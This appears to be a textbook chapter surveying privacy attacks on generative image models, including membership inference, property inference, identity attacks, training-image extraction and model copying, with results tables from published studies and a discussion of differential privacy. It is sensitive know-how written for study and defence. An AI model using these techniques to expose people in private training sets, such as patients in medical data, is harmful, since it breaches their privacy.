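Latent recovery means searching for the latent vector whose output comes closest to a given image $x$:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|^2.$$

The search works like the search for a private class, except that it uses the distance to one picture instead of the class score. The distance left at the end is the recovery error.

Most real images differ somewhat from anything a generator can produce. Training brings the generator's possible outputs closer to the training images. A large network trained on few images may end up able to reproduce them almost exactly, but not other images of the same kind. The size of this effect depends on the loss. A VAE's loss includes the distance between each training image and its reconstruction, so training lowers the quantity that the test measures. A GAN's generator learns about the training images only through the discriminator, so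 it never has to match a particular image.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) compared recovery errors on training and held-out images for several kinds of generator in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*. They first checked that the search works, since a failed search would make a training image look as if it had not been in the training set. They tested it on images produced by each generator, for which a perfect latent vector must exist. For most generators, the search recovered these images almost exactly. For one GAN, it found a plausible match for only 68% of training photographs from a single starting point, but for 98% after ten restarts. For another, trained on pictures of bedrooms, it never recovered the generated images, so they excluded that GAN.

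They then took the median recovery error on each set and expressed the gap between the two medians as a share of the held-out error. A gap of 97% means that the generator reproduced its training images with about 3% of the error it made on new ones. The table gives the gaps for generators of celebrity faces. The first kind, GLO (generative latent optimisation), pairs each training image with a fixed random vector and trains the generator to turn the vector into the image. The second kind is an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images and is trained together with a discriminator.

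| Generator | 128 training images | 1,024 | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97% | 76% | 18% | 4% |
| Autoencoder with a discriminator | 90% | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| Three ordinary GANs | not trained | not trained | not trained | 1% to 2% |

Webster and colleagues concluded that they could not detect overfitting in ordinary GANs but could detect it in generators whose loss includes a reconstruction error. Their evidence for the second finding is good, but the comparison is weak. They couldn't train a good GAN on a small set, and with 26,000 images their test found no overfitting in the other generators either. Because the test uses a median, it would also miss a generator that had memorised a few dozen of the 26,000 images.

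Their other checks show that memorisation is easy to overlook. The Fréchet inception distance was about the same whether they compared GLO's output with the training images or with unseen ones. Searching for the training image nearest to each generated one is also unreliable, because a mirrored copy of a face can be further from the original in pixel distance than a different face is. A GAN trained on pictures of towers generated recognisable Eiffel Towers, so a generator may reveal a specific object without copying any one photograph of it.

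### What the attacker can see

An attacker can turn recovery error into a membership test by setting a threshold and treating any image whose error falls below it as a training image. Researchers usually report the test's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it ranks a random training image as more likely to be a member than a random image from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

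Attackers with less access need other scores. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attackers who have only a batch of generated samples, those who can also choose the latent vectors, those who have the generator's weights, and those who have the discriminator too. The last case is rare because owners normally discard the discriminator after training.

LOGAN, an attack that Hayes and colleagues published in 2019, uses a GAN's discriminator to test whether an image was in the training set. The discriminator learns to give real training images high scores, so if it has memorised them, it will score them above other real images. An attacker without access to the discriminator trains a new GAN on samples from the target generator and uses the new discriminator instead. That discriminator was not trained on the private images, so it can identify one only if the target tends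 to generate similar images.

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, ran the discriminator version of LOGAN against GANs trained on a tenth of a standard dataset. The attacker had to pick out 100 training images mixed with 100 others. On CIFAR-10, 97.6% of the picks were right, but on handwritten digits the attack did no better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 generator's images were too blurry to show any recognisable object. Its discriminator had therefore memorised photographs that the generator couldn't reproduce, and an owner who publishes only the generator withholds most of that information.

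Their own attack needs only samples. It draws a million of them, $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, and counts how many fall close to the image under test:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[d(g_i, x) \leq \varepsilon\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the distance $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker sets $\varepsilon$ to the median distance from a candidate image to its nearest sample, so half the candidates have at least one sample within $\varepsilon$. The attacker measures distance along the 40 directions in which images vary most (120 for CIFAR-10) instead of on raw pixels. A similar estimate that also gave weight to distant samples did no better than guessing, so the information about membership comes from the rare samples that nearly copy a candidate.

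The counting attack picked the right images 60% of the time against a VAE trained on 6,000 digits. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 51% against the GAN and 52% against the VAE, as we would expect when the samples are too blurry to come close to any real picture.

An attacker who has the whole VAE can encode $x$, draw latent vectors from the resulting Gaussian, decode them and average the distances between the decoded images and $x$. The attack's accuracy was 70% for digits, 57% for pictures of clothing and 98.5% for CIFAR-10. Since this average is part of the loss the VAE was trained to minimise, the attack amounts to comparing the training loss on one image with the training loss on others.

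### Correcting for images that are easy to reproduce

Some images are easy for any generator to reproduce. A face against a plain background may have a low recovery error even if the generator has never seen it, and a face half hidden by a patterned hat may have a high one although it was in the training set. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the error that a second generator makes on the same image. They train this reference generator on related data that doesn't overlap with the target's:

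$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x, G_v) - L(x, G_r).$$

Here $G_v$ is the target generator, $G_r$ is the reference generator, and $L$ is the smallest distance the attacker can find between $x$ and any output of the generator in question.

For example, suppose the target comes within 0.20 of each of two X-rays. By that distance alone, they are equally likely to be training images. The reference comes within 0.50 of the first and 0.22 of the second, so subtracting its distances gives corrected scores of −0.30 and −0.02. The target comes much closer than the reference to the first X-ray, which suggests that the hospital trained on it. The second is easy for both models to reproduce. A third X-ray, with distances of 0.40 for the target and 0.65 for the reference, would look like a non-training image under the uncorrected test, but its corrected score of −0.25 is close to that of the first.

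Chen and colleagues derive the correction from Bayes' rule. They assume that training is exponentially less likely to produce a given generator the larger its total error on the training images, and that half of the candidates are training images. The odds that $x$ is a training image then depend on how the target's error on $x$ compares with the error of a typical generator that never saw it, and they estimate the latter from a single reference. The resulting probability is

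$$P(x \text{ in training set}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_{\text{cal}}(x)}}.$$

This gives 57% for the first X-ray and 50.5% for the second. The attacker uses only the ranking and a threshold. The percentages can't be treated as probabilities because the scale of the distance is arbitrary, and multiplying all distances by ten would change them.

How the attacker finds the smallest distance depends on their access to the generator. They can take the nearest of 20,000 samples, search by trying out latent vectors, or use gradient descent if they have the weights. The distance is the sum of pixel differences, a measure of perceptual difference and a penalty on latent vectors of unusual length. The table gives the AUC for generators trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs. PGGAN is a GAN for high-quality faces, and VAEGAN trains a VAE's decoder against a discriminator.

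| What the attacker has | Attack | PGGAN | VAEGAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | LOGAN with a new GAN | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Samples | Counting nearby samples | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Samples | Corrected distance | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Choice of latent vector | Corrected distance | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Generator's weights | Corrected distance | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Whole model | LOGAN's discriminator (for the VAE, reconstruction error) | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

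No attack did much better than guessing when the attacker had only samples. When the attacker had the weights, the correction raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.68 for PGGAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 for VAEGAN, but an older GAN stayed at 0.55. The corrected distance also beat the reconstruction attack on the VAE, even though the reconstruction attack uses the encoder as well.

These results look stronger than they otherwise would because Chen and colleagues chose the training photographs person by person, so the photographs outside the training set were of other people. When they chose photographs at random, the uncorrected white-box AUC for PGGAN fell from 0.59 to 0.54. The test therefore partly detects whether a person appeared in the training set, which is closer to class-level than to sample-level information.

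The training images and outsiders also came from the same collection, so a poorly matched reference affected both equally. In practice, the hospital's X-ray machine might produce images with slightly unusual contrast that the reference never learned. Every X-ray from that machine would then get a low corrected score, whether or not the hospital had trained on it.

### Testing several images at once

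One photograph gives weak evidence, but people often contribute many. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*, consider an attacker who knows that $n$ images were either all in the training set or all outside it, such as the pictures from one person's phone. Instead of searching for each latent vector separately, the attacker trains a small network $A$ that takes an image and outputs a latent vector, and adjusts it to lower the average error over the group:

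$$\min_A \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - G(A(x_i))\|.$$

The attacker trains the network from random weights for each group, which requires access to the generator's weights. If the final error is low, the attacker concludes that the whole group was in the training set.

| Target | One image | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, 60,000 digits | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
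| VAE, 60,000 digits | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| GAN, 12,500 celebrity photographs | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.71 | not tested |
| VAE, 12,500 celebrity photographs | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.79 | not tested |
| GAN, 1,000 chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| VAE, 1,000 chest X-rays | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not tested | not tested |

The AUC figures for large groups are rough because Liu and colleagues divided 512 images of digits into groups, which leaves only eight groups of 64 on each side. This may explain why the VAE's score drops between groups of 8 and groups of 16. Overall, AUC still clearly rises with group size, so a generator that looks safe when the attacker tests one image at a time may not be safe for someone who contributed dozens.

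Liu and colleagues estimate from their GANs of digits that a generator needs about $1{,}000n$ training images to resist attacks on groups of $n$ images. The other GANs in the table roughly fit this estimate, since the one trained on 1,000 X-rays is vulnerable to attacks on single images. The VAE of digits doesn't fit, because attacks on groups of 8 reach 0.81, while by this estimate it should resist groups of up to about 60.

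Hilprecht and colleagues found the same effect with a different test. They designed it for a regulator who suspects that a company trained on records it had no right to use. The regulator takes 100 suspect records and 100 that the company can't have used, scores all 200, and picks the set with more of the 100 highest scores. Against the VAE trained on 6,000 digits, the counting attack was right 60% of the time for single images but almost always right for sets. Against the GAN, it picked the right set 75% of the time.

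This test always picks one of the two sets, even if the company used neither. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest repeating it with different subsets to check that the result isn't chance. Repetition wouldn't help if the suspect records are easier to reproduce than the comparison records. The regulator would then need a correction like Chen and colleagues', or comparison records from the same source.

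VAEs were more exposed than GANs in most of these experiments, which fits the difference between their losses. The chest X-rays are the exception, but Liu and colleagues used a different kind of network for that GAN, with extra connections between layers, so the two models differed in architecture as well as loss. The advantage of GANs also depends on the owner keeping the discriminator private.

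### Training-set size and differential privacy

The number of training images affects the attack's success more than almost anything else. Chen and colleagues trained PGGAN on between 64 and 20,000 celebrity photographs. When the attacker had only generated samples, the uncorrected attack had an AUC of 1.00 for up to 256 photographs, 0.95 for 1,024, 0.58 for 4,096 and 0.51 for 20,000. So GANs memorise small training sets, which Webster and colleagues had been unable to test.

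Small training sets are common where privacy matters most. Chen and colleagues also attacked generators of intensive-care records, each a list of 1,071 yes-or-no entries about a patient. Using samples alone, the corrected attack reached 0.89 against a GAN trained on 1,024 patients and 0.56 against one trained on 8,192. An attack using that GAN's discriminator still reached 0.98 at 8,192 patients. A second GAN, designed for medical records, was much harder to attack, with 0.55 at 1,024 patients.

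Adding data protects some generators more slowly than others. When Hilprecht and colleagues raised the VAE's training set from 6,000 to 24,000 digits, the counting attack went from picking the right set nearly 100% of the time to 58%, but the reconstruction attack still picked it 98.5% of the time. The choice of images matters too. Liu and colleagues trained a new GAN on the images that an earlier GAN reproduced worst. The new GAN produced more varied images than one trained on a random selection, but was easier to attack.

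Differential privacy directly limits the influence of each example. Chen and colleagues trained PGGAN with the standard method. It caps the length of each photograph's gradient, so that no photograph can change the weights much in one step, and then adds random noise. The table gives the uncorrected AUC.

| Training photographs | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with samples, ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
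| Attack with samples, private training | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Attack with weights, ordinary training | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Attack with weights, private training | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

With 20,000 photographs, private training lowered the corrected white-box AUC from 0.68 to 0.59. Training took ten times as long, and the Fréchet inception distance rose from 14.9 to 15.6, a slight loss of quality.

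These generators are formally differentially private, but the guarantee is too weak to rule anything out. Chen and colleagues used the most noise that still gave good pictures, and the resulting $\varepsilon$ was above $10^{10}$. The guarantee then allows one photograph to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Clipping and a little noise did make these particular attacks less effective, as the lower scores show, but a better attack could undo the gain. They did not test the other generators because private training ruined their images. It is still unknown from this experiment whether a generator of faces can be both useful and private with a meaningful $\varepsilon$.

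### Latent diffusion models

Many of today's diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models. A VAE first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, and the diffusion model learns to remove noise from these arrays. To generate an image, the diffusion model turns random noise into an array, and the VAE's decoder turns that array into an image. The owner trains the VAE first and then leaves it unchanged.

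An attacker who can query the noise-predicting network directly has a simple membership test. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, give the network the image itself, with no noise added, and measure the length of the noise it predicts. A network that fitted its training set perfectly would predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(x, t) \approx \frac{x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, \mu_t(x)}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}},$$

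where $\mu_t(x)$ is an average of the training images that gives nearby ones far more weight. At an early step $t$, nearly all of the image remains and $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1. If $x$ is a training image, it dominates the average, so $\mu_t(x)$ is almost equal to $x$ and the predicted noise is close to zero. If $x$ is new, the average lands on other images and the prediction is longer. Real networks fit their training sets less exactly, so the difference is smaller.

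The same researchers then asked whether every part of the array carries this information equally. In *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, November 2025), they measured how much the VAE's decoder stretches space around each image. The influence of a latent number is the squared length of its column in the decoder's Jacobian. If raising one latent number by 0.1 moves the image by a distance of 2, and raising another by the same amount moves it by 0.05, their influences are 400 and 0.25. They also combined the 20 strongest directions into an overall measure of stretching.

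One study sorted images into four groups by how much the decoder stretches space around them overall, then ran membership inference attacks on each group separately. The attacks worked best on the most stretched group and worst on the least stretched. The difference was large for CIFAR-10 and small for CelebA, where the decoder stretches space almost evenly.

Within each image, they discarded the 40% of latent numbers with the least influence and computed the length of the predicted noise from the rest. The table also gives the share of training images that the test correctly identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of images that weren't in the training set. This share matters more than the AUC to anyone who needs to be sure about a particular image. The last three rows are for versions of Stable Diffusion that Rao and colleagues trained further on a small dataset.

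| Training data | AUC, all latent numbers | AUC, 60% of them | Caught at 1% false alarms, all | Caught at 1% false alarms, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 20% | 25% |
| CelebA | 0.85 | 0.88 | 11% | 17% |
| ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.73 | 4% | 8% |
| Pokémon drawings | 0.94 | 0.95 | 20% | 52% |
| MS-COCO photographs | 0.94 | 0.97 | 30% | 49% |
| Flickr photographs | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

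Three other attacks on diffusion models also improved on all six datasets. Discarding 40% of the latent numbers at random made the attack slightly worse, so the gain depends on which ones are discarded.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Rao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model gets a clearer training signal from latent numbers with more influence, and so memorises them more. But they point out that the decoder plays no part in training the diffusion model, which treats the latent arrays as ordinary data. The VAE may store the details of each image in the latent numbers to which the decoder is sensitive, and leave the others close to random noise. Those others would then contain nothing useful to memorise and would only blur the attacker's measurement.

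Most services don't let users query the noise-predicting network. Lian, Cai and colleagues (January 2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, describe an attack on fine-tuned models that needs only the finished picture and the ability to supply the starting noise. It relies on a quirk of training. Even at the noisiest step, Stable Diffusion's training images keep about 7% of their original strength, so the network never trains on pure noise and learns to use the faint trace of the image. The attack has two steps:

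1. Take the image under test and its caption, and run the denoising process of the public version of the model backwards. This turns the image into starting noise that still contains traces of it.
2. Give this noise and the caption to the fine-tuned target, and measure how far the picture it produces is from the original.

In this form of latent recovery, the public model supplies the latent vector, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it. Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 416 to 2,500 images. The attack's AUC was 0.82 for Pokémon drawings, 0.89 for a set of captioned images, 0.90 for MS-COCO and 0.76 for Flickr. With the same captions but random starting noise, it was 0.56, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.57, respectively. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 14% to 22% of the training images.

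The AUC depends heavily on the captions. When an image-captioning model wrote them, the AUC fell to 0.71 for the captioned images, 0.64 for MS-COCO and 0.58 for Flickr. An attacker who found a photograph online would seldom know which caption the owner used, so the lower figures are more realistic. The choice of public model matters less. The AUC was still 0.77 when the attacker inverted the image with SDXL-turbo, whose design differs substantially from the target's.

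### Memorisation before any copy appears

The standard check for memorisation in a diffusion model is to generate many images and count near-copies of training images. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (October 2026) show in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a model can pass this check after it has begun to memorise. They study basins, regions around an image from which denoising leads back to that image. To detect a basin, they sample the model's denoising directions around the image and measure how strongly these point inwards.

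One study trained a model on 1,024 small greyscale faces and compared training images with held-out ones during training. For the first 45,000 steps, the measurements were the same for both. By step 65,000, the directions pointed inwards more strongly around the training images. The first copy of a training image appeared among the generated images at step 90,000, and copies did not exceed 1% of those images until step 155,000. Larger training sets delayed all of these changes roughly in proportion to their size.

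A single generation starts from pure noise and rarely lands in one of these basins. Verma and colleagues therefore used cyclic denoising, which adds some noise to a finished image, removes it, and repeats this hundreds of times. The image drifts until it falls into a basin and stays there. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, copies of training images made up 0.1% of ordinary generations and more than 30% of images after 500 cycles. Cycling also produced copies in some models whose ordinary generations contained none.

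They also prove that, if a model has fitted its training set exactly, one cycle that starts at training image $x_i$ ends there again with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-d_{ij}^2 / 8q},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance to training image $j$ and $q$ is the amount of noise in each cycle. Suppose $q$ is 2. With a single other training image at a distance of 10, the model returns to $x_i$ at least 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 others at that distance, the guarantee shrinks to about 3%, and if they are at a distance of 20 it is practically 100% again. Isolated images are therefore the easiest to hold on to. This may also be why Liu and colleagues' GAN leaked more when they trained it on the images that were hardest to reproduce.

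Unlike the membership tests, cycling can produce a training image that the attacker has never seen, which is sample-level reconstruction. But an attacker without the training set can see that a run has settled and still can't tell whether it settled on a training image. Early in the training of a CIFAR-10 model, 51% of cycling runs settled on images that matched no single training image, such as stripes and patches of colour. Later the share was 16%, and some of these images contained recognisable objects. It fell to 1% only near the end of training.

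Verma and colleagues also tried cycling on Stable Diffusion, without further training. They measured how much more strongly the denoising directions point inwards with the prompt than without it, and used the difference to separate 500 prompts that make the model reproduce training images from 2,000 that don't. The AUC rose from 0.81 before cycling to 0.94 after 60 cycles. A simpler detector from 2024, which needs no cycling, reached 0.99 on the same prompts. Both detectors classify prompts, so an attacker who has a photograph can't use either one to find out whether the model was trained on it.

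## What a generator's samples reveal about its whole training set

A generator learns to imitate its training set as a whole, so its samples can reveal facts about that set even if no membership test can detect any individual example in it. If a third of the X-rays from a hospital's generator show an enlarged heart, probably about a third of the X-rays it was trained on do too. The hospital may not want a competitor or an insurer to know this proportion.

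### Estimating a share by counting

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, were the first to try property inference on generators. The simplest version of their attack needs only samples:

1. Collect samples from the target, 20,000 in their main tests.
2. Run each one through a classifier for the attribute of interest, such as one that tells men from women.
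3. Take the share of samples with that attribute as the estimate for the training set.

They tried this on five tasks. For each, they trained 40 target GANs on data in which the true share was 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the tasks.

| Training data | Attribute | Accuracy of the classifier | Error, 20,000 random samples | Error, 100 chosen latent vectors |
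|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 celebrity photographs (CelebA) | Men | over 95% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 10,800 photographs of Asian faces (AFAD) | Aged 18 to 20 | about 80% | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| 4,200 US census records | Income over $50,000 | over 86% | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Chance explains little of the error in the fourth column. With 20,000 samples and a true share of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. The rest must come from the classifier or from a generator that doesn't reproduce its training set exactly.

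The last column is for an attacker who can choose the latent vectors. This attacker first trains 100 GANs, 20 for each of the five known mixes, and then looks for one set of latent vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ that gives the right answer on all of them:

$$\min_{z_1, \ldots, z_n} \; \sum_{k=1}^{100} \mathcal{L}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(G_k(z_i)),\; P_k\right).$$

Here $G_k$ is one of the attacker's GANs, $P_k$ is the share of its training data with the attribute, $f$ is the attribute classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. The attacker starts from random vectors, adjusts them by gradient descent, feeds them to the target and counts as before. The attacker uses the GANs trained on known mixes only to choose the vectors.

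With fewer than about 150 samples, the chosen vectors usually beat the same number of random ones in four of the five tasks, all but CelebA. Chance alone would put an estimate from 100 random faces off by about four points on average, well below the 9.8 points in the table. It isn't obvious why the method works, since two GANs trained separately need not put men in the same part of the latent space. Training 100 GANs to save a few hundred samples makes sense only if the owner charges a lot for samples or watches for large requests.

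Counting attributes in generated samples also reveals their proportions in a diffusion model's training set. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) attacked models trained on census, banking and medical records. Each generated record includes the person's sex or age, so the attacker needs no classifier. The errors were below two percentage points on all 12 attributes tested, and between zero and seven points for models of faces. The estimates settled after about 500 samples and were more accurate for better diffusion models.

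The method has changed little since. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate networks of nodes and links. *QuanText* (2026) describes only a small body of work on generative models, most of which assumes that the distribution of generated samples reflects that of the private data.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues also tried a ready-made classifier on the output of GANs trained on the Asian faces. When 30% of the training photographs showed men, the classifier estimated that 59% of the generated faces did. It gave 56% for the training photographs themselves, so the error came almost entirely from the classifier.

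An attacker who knows how often the classifier errs can correct for it. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the formula. Let $p$ be the true share of women among the generated faces, $a_w$ the share of women that the classifier labels correctly and $a_m$ the same for men. The faces it labels as women are the women it gets right plus the men it gets wrong, so their expected share is

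$$q = p\,a_w + (1 - p)(1 - a_m), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{q - (1 - a_m)}{a_w - (1 - a_m)}.$$

Teo and colleagues tested this on faces from a StyleGAN2. Their classifier was right about 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, and it labelled 61.0% of the faces as women. The corrected share is

$$p = \frac{0.610 - 0.017}{0.947 - 0.017} = \frac{0.593}{0.930} \approx 0.638.$$

Paid workers labelled about 9,000 of the faces and put the share at 64.2%. The correction therefore reduced the error from 3.2 to 0.4 percentage points, even though the classifier was about 97% accurate.

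The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by $a_w - (1 - a_m)$. For a classifier that labels about 80% of each sex correctly, the divisor is 0.6, so a three-point error in $q$ becomes a five-point error in $p$. The attacker must also measure the classifier's accuracy on faces similar to the generated ones. Accuracy measured on Western celebrities would not have corrected the estimate for the Asian faces.

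### From the samples to the training set

Even if every sample is counted correctly, a group's share of the samples may differ from its share of the training set. Teo and colleagues found that two GANs trained on celebrity faces generated a more balanced mix of faces than their training data contained. Hu and Pang trained a diffusion model on equal numbers of men and women, and with one sampling method 46% of the faces it generated were men. With a text-to-image model, the share also depends on the prompt. When Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo with the face of "one person", 23% of the results were women, but with "a person" 55% were.

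This matters for auditing, which Zhou and colleagues propose as a use for their attack. An auditor can rely on a generator's samples to check whether it produces too few women. The samples are weaker evidence of whether the owner collected a biased training set, because a GAN like those Teo and colleagues measured would make the set look more balanced than it was. The GANs trained on known mixes might help correct for this. If those trained on 70% women typically produced 66%, an auditor who counted 66% could infer a training share of about 70%, provided the target was trained in much the same way.

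Researchers disagree about how much harm such an estimate does. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, since it reveals a general fact about a dataset and nothing about a particular person. The paper makes an exception for training data that all come from one person, such as health measurements from a smartphone. Its argument is sound for individuals, but property inference can still reveal a data owner's trade secret.

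Zhou and colleagues show that the estimate can help with membership inference too. They start from the corrected distance of Chen and colleagues, which compares how closely the target and a reference generator can reproduce an image, and loosen the threshold for people from the majority group:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) < \varepsilon + \lambda_p\,(2P - 1),$$

where $P$ is the estimated share of training examples that have the candidate's attribute. In their test, 30% of the 2,048 training photographs showed men and $\lambda_p$ was 2. The threshold therefore fell by 0.8 for a man and rose by 0.8 for a woman, and the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

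Most of that gain may have nothing to do with particular photographs. If half the outsiders in the test were women, calling every woman a training example would give an AUC of 0.60. The method helps only when the outsiders have a different mix from the training set.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) estimates what fraction of a collection the investigator already holds was used to train a model. The regulator in Hilprecht and colleagues' test needed comparison records that the company could not have used. Here, the investigator makes them by generating variations of the suspect images with a different family of model, because a diffusion model's images would resemble training data when tested on another diffusion model. The investigator also passes the suspect images through an autoencoder, so that both sets carry similar traces of processing. The investigator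 then computes membership scores for both sets and estimates what mixture of used and unused images would explain the suspect images' scores.

### People from the training set

*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a GAN's faces show people it was trained on, even in new poses. The attacker trains a face recogniser on other photographs of the people being checked, who numbered 8,631 in the main experiment. The attacker then generates about 17,000 faces, assigns each to the person it most resembles, and flags anyone who comes up more than 20 times, ten times the average, as probably in the training set.

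The table gives the results for StyleGAN. The third column is the share of flagged people who were in the training set, and the fourth is the share of people in the training set whom the attack flagged.

| People in the training set | Photographs | Flagged people who were in it | Training people flagged | Correct if flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 25% | 57% | 0.3% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 70% | 37% | 1.3% |
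| 220 | 80,000 | 76% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 43% | 3% | 5% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 14% | 0.3% | 10% |

With 880 people, the attack did little better than guessing. But a large training set doesn't protect people who appear in it unusually often. When Webster and colleagues combined photographs of 2,000 people (20 each) with photographs of 80 others (300 each), the attack flagged 18 of the 80, and 56% of its flags were correct, compared with 0.9% by guessing.

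Some of the false alarms may come from the recogniser, which has to assign every face to someone. In their work on surrogate models, Li and colleagues found that some people are matched to many generated faces whichever GAN produces them. An attacker could correct for this by also counting matches for a GAN trained on other people, much as Chen and colleagues correct for images that are easy to reproduce.

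### Near-copies of training images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce whole training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training set of 160 million captioned images is public. They relied on the fact that a model normally draws a different picture each time someone repeats a prompt. If many of the pictures are almost identical, the model has probably memorised one. The attack works as follows:

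1. Find the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training set, and generate 500 pictures from the caption of each.
2. Divide every picture into 16 tiles, and take the largest distance between matching tiles as the distance between two pictures. (On whole pictures, two unrelated images with grey backgrounds can seem close.)
3. Flag the prompt if at least ten of its 500 pictures are all nearly identical to one another.
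4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training images.

They counted a picture as extracted if its distance from a training image,

$$\ell_2(a, b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - b_i)^2},$$

was at most 0.15 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Of 175 million generated pictures, 94 distinct images passed, and 109 counted as near-copies when people judged them by eye. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale, and many of the copies were within 0.05. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. The test is strict. A new and perfectly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count, because it wasn't close to any single training photograph.

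An attacker without the training set could use the third step, which is fairly reliable, since the 50 highest-ranked images were all real copies. Choosing the prompts is harder, because Nasr and colleagues used the training set to find duplicated images and their captions. Most of the images they extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual images and extracted none.

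Google's Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on fewer images, leaked more. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set and three of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared only once. The second result is more worrying, because most private records appear only once.

To compare diffusion models with GANs, Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10 and searched for near-copies of training images. A fixed distance threshold did not work on such small pictures, because any two pictures of blue sky are close to each other. They instead checked whether a picture was much closer to one training image than to that image's 50 nearest neighbours. The two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, and the five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. The best diffusion model reproduced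 twice as many images as the best GAN, although both had a Fréchet inception distance of 2.9.

Their explanation is similar to the one for VAEs, since diffusion models are also trained to reconstruct their training images. They also conclude that better models memorise more. This holds for the best GAN, but the second-best reproduced only 57 images, fewer than either of two much worse GANs.

Diffusion models and GANs tend to memorise the same images. In a separate experiment, diffusion models reproduced 1,280 training images and a GAN reproduced 361, with 244 in common. Only about ten would overlap by chance, so something about the images makes them easy to memorise.

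These counts are a minimum. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that extraction can produce only what a model has memorised, but may not produce all of it. Newer models may also memorise in less obvious ways. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer fully reproduced an image that version 1.4 had copied, but still drew a person in the same pose. The researchers could trace the pose to the original because they already knew what the older model had memorised.

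Extracted images are also a poor guide to the training set as a whole. A recognisable person appears in 58% of the copies, but this is weak evidence of how common such photographs are among the 160 million training images, because the search began with the most duplicated ones.

### Copying the generator

Attackers can also train their own generator on a target's samples, much as others train surrogates of classifiers. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) describes an attacker who collects 50,000 samples from a target GAN and trains a new GAN on them as if they were real photographs. The copy can be closer to the target than to the private data. The table gives both Fréchet inception distances for copies that all use the PGGAN design.

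| Target and its training data | Target to private data | Copy to target | Copy to private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, celebrity faces | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN, churches | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| SNGAN (a weaker GAN), celebrity faces | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN, churches | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |

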